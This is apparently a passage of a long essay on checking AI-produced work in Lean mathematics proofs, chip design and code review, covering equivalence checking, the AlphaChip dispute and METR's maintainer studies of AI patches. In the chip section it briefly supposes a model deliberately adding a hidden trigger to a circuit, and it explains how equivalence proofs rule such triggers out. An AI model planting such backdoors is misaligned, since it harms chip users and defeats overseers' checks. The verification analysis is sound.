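*Maestro* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write Lean proofs, has a subtler example from a benchmark of competition problems. The task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The Lean version ends in `Irrational (f 1/2)`, but Lean parses `f 1/2` as f(1)/2. f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, and infinitely many of them must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2. The sum therefore diverges. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so the formal statement is that 0 is irrational.

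The agents proved 22 benchmark statements false. Most were false because of errors in the formalisation, and in one case the source paper itself was wrong. Disproof revealed these errors because they made the statements false, but it would not have revealed an error that made a statement too easy to prove.

### Statements too long to read

Careful reading works well when the statement is short. But an attempt to state the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. Each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

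The company Axiom has announced a formally verified proof of the classification. The final statement is a few lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines define the groups on the list, and so determine what the statement means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

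He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had dropped a sporadic group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should exist. But if the statement says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it could still be proved with a faulty definition that added an extra entry. And there is no such evidence for a formal conjecture until somebody proves it.

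One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result that the November proof has since superseded. The formal statement of the October result is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute over an earlier OpenAI result raises a second concern, that Lean checked the right statement but not the written proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The equations describe how fluids flow, and a singularity is a point where a smooth flow breaks down. In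 *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) draws attention to the formal Lean proof that OpenAI released with the paper.

The paper and the Lean proof are separate documents. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts for the August results with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a successful formalisation is no evidence that the manuscript is correct. An AI system typically counts as successful once Lean accepts some proof of the right theorem. That proof need not follow the written one, and if the written one contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

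They demonstrate this with an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, so the theorem has a valid formal proof even though the written proof is still wrong.

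They then found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from the Navier–Stokes paper. The first concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function that repeats in two variables. To control m derivatives of φ, the paper uses bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code uses bounds on m + 5. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by a factor of about |k|, and one of the extra derivatives is used to offset this. The remaining derivatives give a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean proof. In two dimensions both sums are finite, so both estimates hold, but the Lean estimate is weaker.

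The second mismatch is in a bound on the pressure, used to prove that two supposed solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the code proves it using different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and neither example suggests that it is. The paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives follows from the standard argument just sketched, and the weaker estimate was evidently enough for the Lean proof. But Bastounis and colleagues are right that people have been confusing whether the result is true with whether the paper's argument for it is correct. If the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof establishes that solutions can blow up. Anyone who wants to know whether the paper's argument is correct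 still has to read all 120-odd pages of it.

A correct formal proof gives some information about the written one, contrary to their stronger claim that it gives none. If the theorem were false, the written proof would have to contain a mistake, and the Lean proof at least shows that the theorem is true. Where a lemma in the code matches one in the paper, the kernel has confirmed that lemma too.

One of the August results, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, shows the same split. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number point inside it. The formal proof has no gaps, but one reviewer of the written version called for major revision because parts of the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly classify this as "verification incomplete", since nobody has found an error. They also record that an early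 audit of another August proof wrongly reported an error. Software extracting text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, which they summarise by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p from an infinite list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r doesn't exist, so a faithful translator should decline to translate the statement.

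To know whether to decline, the translator must determine whether any n works. Confirming that a given n works means ruling out infinitely many possible solutions, so this is one infinite search inside another. No algorithm can determine this for every polynomial, even with an oracle for the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). More complex definitions add further layers of search, without limit.

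A Lean check may not reveal the problem. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives a verdict and is never wrong, which shows much less about practice than the slogan suggests. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell" or asks the author to prove that n exists. Similarly, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether programs stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs stop.

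Mathematicians sometimes assume that something exists without proving it, and formalisation can expose this. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an AI system that got stuck on a minimum while formalising a published theorem. The original proof had assumed, without showing it, that the minimum was well defined, though the theorem was still correct.

Other projects have kept close to the written text with good results. The AI agents in *KAPPA* (2026) check statistics papers one result at a time and track which results depend on which lemmas. In one paper with a published correction, they found both points that the correction addresses. They also proved in Lean that a condition the printed argument needs fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) and holds from there on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalizes a result in quantum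 complexity theory and comes with numbered notes on gaps in the printed proof. One note covers a printed condition, k ≥ md, that had to become k ≥ 400md.

Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks gives more reason to worry than the theorem does. In spring 2026 the company claimed to have turned 26 textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. It counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, in a Lean community discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

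### Reading specifications instead of proofs

A formal theorem's meaning depends only on its statement and the definitions it relies on, so a person can check what it says without reading the proof. Using shared definitions that others have already vetted, like those in Mathlib, leaves even less to read. Specialists are now building libraries for fields that Mathlib barely covers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes one for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, whose maintainer added the core theory within two months.

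Keeping the statement in a separate file, like the "challenge" files that Comparator uses, also helps. The file for paper 194 contains Corollary 5.4 instead of Lech's conjecture. Separating the statement from the proof let Buzzard point out this mismatch without discussing the proof, though it didn't prevent the mismatch.

Mathematicians can learn to read such files fairly quickly. Taylor, who thinks he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that roughly 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI had formalised his papers correctly. In what he calls semi-autoformalisation, a person guides the definitions and statements and AI writes the code. But Taylor knew what he had meant in his own papers. The October papers list "OpenAI" as their author, so a reader unsure of a theorem's intended meaning has no mathematician to ask.

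Reading a theorem's formal statement doesn't help anyone learn from its proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that a certificate is a poor substitute for people questioning a proof until it convinces them. To question a proof this way, people need papers written for readers. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. Bastounis and colleagues want written proofs like these to go through ordinary peer review. That seems right for the papers, but other mathematicians needn't wait for it before using a theorem whose formal statement they have checked.

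For the theorems themselves, people now mainly need to read specifications, which is far less work than refereeing. At an hour each, the 290 theorems with Lean code would take one specialist about seven working weeks, though some, like the classification of finite simple groups, would need much more than an hour. But a mistake the reader overlooks is more likely to go undetected, because Lean's kernel rejects bad proof steps but may well accept a proof that relies on a bad definition.

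## Chip design: logic, layouts and radio circuits produced by AI

When an engineer asks an AI model to shrink an existing circuit, the old circuit serves as an exact specification, because the new one must produce the same outputs for every input. Chip companies routinely prove this kind of equivalence, whether a person or a program made the change. The engineer therefore has an easier job than readers of OpenAI's mathematics papers, who have to work out whether each formal statement matches the theorem.

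Other parts of a chip have no such specification. A layout can obey every rule and still be worse than one nobody tried. Engineers can judge the metal shapes that guide waves in a radio chip only by simulating and measuring them.

### AI rewrites of circuit descriptions

Engineers describe logic in languages such as Verilog and its successor SystemVerilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies which values the chip stores in its registers and how it computes new ones at each tick of the clock. A synthesis tool turns the code into logic gates and simplifies the logic between registers. It usually leaves the registers where the designer put them, so rewriting the RTL can yield savings that the tool can't.

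AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score them, and the best ones feed into the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it removed unnecessary bits from a highly optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU, its chip for AI. The change was simple, and Google's synthesis tools independently found the same redundancy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Neither post includes that circuit, so outsiders can't judge how counterintuitive it is.

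OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and that it was using the same approach on AMD's hardware. Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* gives the details. One rewritten multiplier in Jalapeño takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI has tested these changes in manufactured chips. At AMD, the models edited the SystemVerilog of a flagship GPU design that engineers had refined for years, improving power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

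The 14% is not a gain in the speed of the whole GPU, and OpenAI hasn't said how it divides among power, performance and area. Leiphone also notes that sending a design for manufacture is not the same as measuring a finished chip.

Engineers can sometimes reconstruct what a model did. *CktEvo* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models improve whole repositories of circuit code, and reports a manual audit of the changes. The audit found recognisable strategies, such as turning long chains of nested conditions into parallel expressions and merging separate status flags into one register. On an audio circuit, DeepSeek-v3 cut the delay from 1.79 to 1.60 nanoseconds without changing the area. An audit like this explains where the gain came from, but it is a poor way to check whether the new circuit is correct.

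### How equivalence checking works

Suppose a chip squares whole numbers using a general multiplier, with the same number n fed to both inputs. Write n₀ for the lowest binary digit of n and n₁ for the next one up. The multiplier computes the second-lowest digit of the answer as

$$(n_1 \text{ AND } n_0) \text{ XOR } (n_0 \text{ AND } n_1),$$

where XOR gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An AI model proposes to delete this logic and wire the digit permanently to 0. An equivalence checker tests the proposal as follows:

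1. It connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs.
2. It joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ.
3. It combines these gates into a single wire that carries a 1 if any pair differs. Engineers call the joined circuit a *miter*.
4. It has a solver search for an input that puts a 1 on that wire.
5. If the solver finds one, the rewrite is wrong and the input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the checker accepts the rewrite.

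In this example the two bracketed terms are always equal, so the digit is always 0 and the rewrite is correct. If the model had wired the third-lowest digit to 0 instead, the solver could have returned n = 2, whose square is 4, or 100 in binary.

The solver's problem is essentially the 3-SAT problem from the first section. Each gate becomes a few conditions on true-or-false variables. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three conditions: "c is false or a is true", "c is false or b is true", and "c is true, or a is false, or b is false". One more condition requires the final wire to be true. An assignment that satisfies all the conditions gives an input on which the circuits differ. A "no" answer therefore means that the circuits are equivalent, which is a universal claim that no such input exists.

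Testing can't establish that a circuit of realistic size gives the right output for every input. A circuit with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²² years, roughly a trillion times the age of the universe.

A solver can avoid checking every case separately because it rules out cases in bulk. If it proves that the circuits can't differ when the lowest digits of both inputs are 1, it has ruled out a quarter of all cases, 2¹²⁶ of them, in one step. It also finds wires in the two circuits that always carry the same value as each other and merges them, which shrinks the rest of the problem. This works well when the rewritten circuit keeps much of the original structure. Two multipliers with very different structures are notoriously hard to compare, and engineers often have to split the proof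 into parts or use algebraic methods.

A solver that runs out of time hasn't shown that the circuit is wrong. When they find no difference, many solvers can output a proof of that result, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Users then don't have to trust either the solver or the AI model.

### Circuits that remember

Unlike the squaring circuit, most of a chip has memory, so its outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones. Small changes to the code can alter when a value arrives. Suppose a circuit copies a into b and b into c at each tick. If it makes the copies one after the other, the new value of a reaches both b and c on the same tick. If it makes them at the same time, c receives the old value of b, and a's value reaches c one tick later.

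Verilog has two forms of assignment. Blocking assignments run in order, so each can use the result of an earlier one, while non-blocking assignments in the same block all read the old values before any of them is updated. *CktEvo* lists conversion from blocking to non-blocking assignments as an example of a functionally equivalent variation. The conversion is equivalent only when no assignment depends on the result of an earlier one, and a model could easily get this wrong.

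To compare circuits with memory, a *sequential* equivalence checker looks for a relation R between the states of the old circuit, s, and those of the new one, t. The relation must satisfy two conditions:

- R(s, t) holds when both circuits have just been reset.
- Whenever R(s, t) holds, every permitted input gives the same outputs from both circuits and takes them to new states for which R holds again.

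By induction, the outputs then agree forever. For example, a controller might use three flags, idle, busy and done, with exactly one on at any time. A model merges them into a two-bit code: 00, 01 or 10. R matches each flag with its code, and a solver can check both conditions without simulating any runs. Three flags have eight possible patterns, but the original circuit never reaches five of them, so the new circuit doesn't need to reproduce its behavior in those five.

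The comparison is harder when the new circuit takes fewer clock cycles. The Jalapeño multiplier produces its result one cycle earlier than the old version, so their outputs can't match cycle for cycle. Engineers can have the checker compare each new output with the old circuit's output one cycle later, but they must then confirm separately that the surrounding circuitry reads the result at the right time.

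Leiphone describes a related danger. In a common arrangement, a circuit must hold its output until the next circuit is ready to take it. If a model removes a register, the resulting circuit might still pass every test in which data flows steadily. But that register may have been the only place to keep the old result when the next circuit pauses just as new data arrives. Without it, the circuit would lose that result.

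OpenAI's models used software from the design-tool company Synopsys to check that each rewrite of an AMD block left its behaviour unchanged. OpenAI has not disclosed which equivalence checks it used or how it matched the states of the original and rewritten designs. Outsiders therefore know that a suitable method exists and that AMD was satisfied, but not how much of each change was proved equivalent and how much was only tested.

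### The Pentium division bug

The best-known failure of chip testing came to light in 1994, when Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers and traced an inconsistency to his computer's Pentium processor. In the most famous example, the Pentium calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

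The Pentium divided by repeatedly looking up the next digit of the answer in a table, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Few divisions used those entries. Intel estimated that about one random pair of numbers in nine billion gave a wrong answer, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing the bug. An equivalence checker can find much rarer faults. A rewrite that fails on one pair out of 2¹²⁸ would pass any feasible amount of random testing, but the checker's solver could not finish without finding that pair.

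Whether equivalence checking would have caught the Pentium bug depends on how the bug arose. Intel said a faulty script had dropped five entries while transferring the table to the hardware design. If so, comparing the hardware with the intended table would have exposed the error. But Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He concluded that the designers had made a mathematical mistake in defining the table. If he is right, the intended table and the hardware contained the same error, and an equivalence checker would have accepted the design.

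The remedy is to check a new design against something more basic than an older one. After the Pentium affair, AMD had its own division algorithm proved correct before releasing its K5 processor. J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a proof checker to show that the algorithm always returns the correctly rounded quotient (*A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, 1998). Their specification was the mathematical definition of division, so it could not repeat a mistake from an earlier chip.

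### What an equivalent circuit can still get wrong

A proof that a circuit is equivalent to a trusted original is unusually good evidence of safety as well as correctness. Suppose a model, accidentally or deliberately, added a hidden trigger that makes a circuit misbehave when it receives one particular 128-bit value. Testers would almost certainly never try that value. A completed equivalence proof rules out every trigger that changes the outputs, as long as it covers all permitted inputs and the whole block.

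Checking that two circuits produce the same outputs doesn't cover properties that the outputs don't reflect. Encryption chips, for example, often store a secret bit x as two bits, r and x XOR r, where r is random. Neither bit alone reveals x, so an attacker who measures the chip's power use learns much less. Because (x XOR r) XOR r always equals x, an optimiser may replace the whole expression with a wire carrying x, which removes this protection without changing the outputs.

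Similarly, some spacecraft chips contain three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, so that a radiation hit on one copy does no harm. Without radiation, a single copy gives the same outputs, so an equivalence checker would pass a design with the other two deleted. The check on the controller with three flags has the same weakness. The original controller might have recovered if a fault pushed it into one of its five unused patterns, but the comparison did not cover those patterns. Engineers can write such requirements into the specification, but someone has to remember them.

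An exact comparison can also reject a useful design. A circuit can add 16 products one after another, which takes 15 steps, or add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes four. The two methods always agree on whole numbers, given enough digits, but they may differ on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The faster circuit may be just as accurate on average, but it isn't equivalent to the slower one. To accept it, engineers have to choose a new specification and decide how much error they can tolerate.

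A circuit designed from scratch is even harder to check, because there is no old one to compare it with. In its November work, OpenAI also had models design two small processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, either by improving the existing code or by starting from a written description. The models generally scored better from the description. But the 9,881 scored runs relied on functional checks, which are incomplete specifications, as are the software tests in the next section. According to Leiphone, the written description could leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and extra instructions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having less to build.

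### Why a legal layout may not be a good one

Once the gates are chosen, someone has to place them on the chip and wire them together. Software can check whether the resulting layout is legal. A design-rule checker measures every wire's width and every gap against the factory's limits, and another program extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the intended one.

Timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths between registers. With a 1 GHz clock, a signal has one nanosecond to travel from one register to the next. If the first register takes 0.10 nanoseconds to release the signal, the logic takes 0.75, and the signal must reach the second register 0.05 before the next clock tick, the path has 0.10 nanoseconds to spare. The analysis covers all the paths without trying any inputs, and engineers repeat it for different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations.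 It may reject a chip that works, because the slowest path may be one that no input ever uses. But if the delay models are right, it won't accept a chip that is too slow.

None of these checks can show that the layout is the best one, or even a good one. There are far too many alternatives to try them all. For 1,000 clusters of gates on a grid of 1,000 squares, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ arrangements. Proofs that no arrangement can beat a certain score exist only for small or special cases. So anyone who claims that an AI system makes better layouts has to compare it with other methods, and the claim depends on which methods they choose and how well they run them.

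### The AlphaChip dispute

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues (*Nature*, 2021), describes a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that places *macros*, the large blocks on a chip that are mostly memory. It learns by reinforcement learning, placing one macro at a time and receiving a score for the finished layout. The paper reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts better than or comparable to those of human experts in power, performance and area.

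Working out the true quality of a layout takes many hours, so AlphaChip learns from a quick substitute:

$$\text{score} = -\,\text{wirelength} - \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} - \gamma \cdot \text{density},$$

where λ and γ are fixed weights. It estimates the wire needed for each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. For three endpoints at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), that is 3 + 4 = 7. A layout with a good score can still turn out badly once the wires are in place.

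Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google had released code but not its TPU designs, and parts of the program were available only in compiled form, so the group had to reconstruct those parts and use public designs. In most of their comparisons, commercial software, human experts or *simulated annealing* matched or beat AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement, and keeps a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls gradually, so the program becomes less likely to accept changes that make the layout worse.

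Igor Markov argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google's *Nature* paper on AlphaChip had left out information needed to reproduce it and had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. He also concluded that AlphaChip performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial tools, and was slower than the commercial tools.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean defended Google's method in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the San Diego group had not run it as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips, and had stopped training too early. The group had also used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and its test designs used older manufacturing technology, at 45 and 12 nanometres. Goldie and colleagues also pointed out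 that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

These are serious objections to the 2023 tests, especially the lack of pre-training, which was central to the original paper, but they don't supply the missing comparison. After Google released pre-training instructions and a pre-trained model, the San Diego group revised its 2023 paper as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In the revised study, simulated annealing beat AlphaChip in both wirelength and the substitute score on a 7-nanometre design with 532 macros, using a fraction of the time and computing. The group had strengthened the annealing program by running many searches in parallel and periodically replacing the worst with copies of the best, a technique from 1994. On another design, all five attempts at pre-training diverged, meaning the training became unstable instead of improving.

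Google's strongest evidence is that it uses the system. According to a September 2024 addendum to the Nature paper, AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. The wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in layouts by human experts. Nature had attached a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated, and removed the warning when it published the addendum. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also cites research that AlphaChip has inspired, which shows its influence but is little evidence that its layouts are better.

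Both sides could be right about what they measured. Google has shown that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for commercial chips and have shorter wires than its own experts' layouts. It has not shown that they beat a well-run annealing program on the same TPU blocks, and outsiders can't make that comparison without the designs. The public evidence does not establish that AlphaChip outperforms the best alternatives, and the latest public tests suggest that it doesn't. The San Diego group considers it an open question whether older methods will stay ahead on large problems of this kind.

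A company that needs one good layout can avoid this question by running AlphaChip, an annealing program and a commercial tool, discarding any layout that breaks a rule, and measuring the rest. Comparing finished layouts is easy, even though nobody can say how far the best of them is from the best possible layout.

### Radio circuits that designers can't explain

On a radio chip, the shape of the metal matters as much as the connections. At tens of gigahertz, waves are short enough for a strip of metal to delay, reflect or combine them. Designers have traditionally started from a few familiar shapes, such as loops and straight lines, and adjusted the dimensions.

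A team led by Princeton University takes the opposite approach, known as inverse design, in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2024). The engineer specifies how the structure should behave, and an algorithm searches for a pattern of metal that does so. Even a coarse grid of 25 by 25 squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10¹⁸⁸ patterns. Fully simulating each candidate would take too long, so the team trained a neural network to predict the results almost instantly, which reduces the search to minutes.

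The resulting patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement. Designers know what the whole structure does, but they can't explain what any single part does, as they could with a loop or a line.

The neural network's prediction is weak evidence that a pattern works, because a search that tries huge numbers of patterns and keeps the highest scorer tends to find ones that the network overrates. The team therefore checked its designs with a conventional simulator, which solves Maxwell's equations (the laws of electricity and magnetism) for the actual shape. The team also had chips manufactured and measured them.

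Measurement is much more informative here than it is for digital logic, because the metal structures are *linear*. If one wave produces one response and a second wave produces another, both waves together produce the sum. Engineers describe a structure with several connections, or ports, by its scattering matrix S. If aⱼ is the wave going into port j, the wave coming out of port i is

$$b_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\, a_j .$$

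To test a structure with four ports, an engineer sends a wave of a given frequency into each port in turn and measures what comes out of all four. The 16 measurements, each a complex number, determine the structure's response to any combination of waves at that frequency. Engineers cannot test a digital circuit this way, because its outputs for a billion inputs may not indicate its output for the next one.

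The engineer still has to repeat the measurement across the frequencies of interest. Engineers could miss a sudden change between two measured frequencies, but sharp resonances are unlikely because metal on a chip loses energy quickly. Other gaps in the testing are more serious. Amplifiers contain transistors, which are not linear, so engineers must also test them at different signal strengths. Engineers also can't tell from measurements at the ports how much a structure disturbs its neighbours, or how the next thousand chips will vary. The simulator can help with these questions, and its predictions deserve more trust once they have matched the measurements.

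### A circuit that worked on only one chip

An experiment from the 1990s shows why a good measurement may not be enough. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of cells, with no clock. A program began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the best. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reports that after about 5,000 generations the circuit did the task perfectly.

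Digital designers would have expected this to be nearly impossible. Signals pass through a logic gate in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and the circuit had no clock to time the tones. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably affected the other cells through the power supply or some other physical coupling.

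The circuit had passed its test, but the test covered one part of one chip at about room temperature. The same configuration performed worse when Thompson loaded it into another part of the chip, and it became unreliable outside a temperature range of about 10°C. The evolved circuit relied on whatever physical properties were available, including some that vary from place to place and that no model of the FPGA described.

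Designers can't explain the Princeton shapes any better than Thompson could at first explain his circuit. But they can predict how the shapes will behave by simulating well-tested physics, without relying on the neural network. If the structure had worked only because of an accident of one chip, the measurement would probably have disagreed with the simulation, which doesn't include that accident. Thompson had no comparable prediction, so success on his chip gave him little reason to expect success on another.

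He later used the same search but scored each candidate on several FPGAs kept at different temperatures. A configuration that exploited the quirks of one chip scored poorly on the others, so evolution produced circuits that tolerated much more variation.

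## Code review: patches, tests and security flaws

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who once read colleagues' code for half an hour a day would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much with the same care. So people must read less carefully or leave some of the checking to machines.

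Programmers usually can't check a change by comparing the new version with the old one, as chip designers do, because most changes are meant to alter what the program does. They propose a change as a *pull request*, which contains the edits (the *patch*) and a description. In open-source projects, a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, reviews the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code. She wants to know whether the patch behaves as it should, whether other people will be able to understand and change it later, and whether it gives attackers a way in.

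A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it helps mainly with behaviour, and only on those inputs. Suppose a server holds a 100-byte message, and users can request part of it by giving a starting position and a length. The tests request 10 bytes from position 0 and 20 bytes from position 50, and both pass. But the programmer forgot to check that the requested part lies inside the message. A request for 20 bytes from position 90 returns the last 10 bytes of the message and the next 10 bytes of the server's memory, which could be part of a password.

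### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's judgement. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the original programmers' tests, which the model could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

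Four of those 15 patches had passed every test, but one of them still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

That sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python tools. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running tests, and 265 of the patches had passed those tests.

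The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For newer models, more of the complaints were only about code quality.

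The 68% is as informative as the headline result, because it shows that maintainers, the best available judges of whether code belongs in their project, rejected about a third of the code their project had already accepted. Most of the disagreement was probably about details, since they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to acceptance. Still, whether a maintainer would merge a patch is a much less exact test than whether the proposed factors multiply to RSA-896.

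METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark in which maintainers define "mergeable" for their own projects. It reports that the best models still struggled when the benchmark was released in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Written criteria let other people apply some of a maintainer's judgement, but each task took about 40 hours of work to prepare, far more than anyone can spend on an ordinary pull request.

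Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally valid solution. This seems to be the rarer error in SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Code can also need fixing after it is merged. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If, for example, 10% of the human ones needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents may get different kinds of tasks, so the study doesn't isolate differences in skill. It also counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

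Some maintainers have stopped giving every patch a full review. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The number of flagged pull requests peaked in May 2026. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The stated reasons ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". Judging a patch by its apparent source is quick, but it relies on that source's track record, which is weak evidence about any single patch.

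### Code written to satisfy the tests

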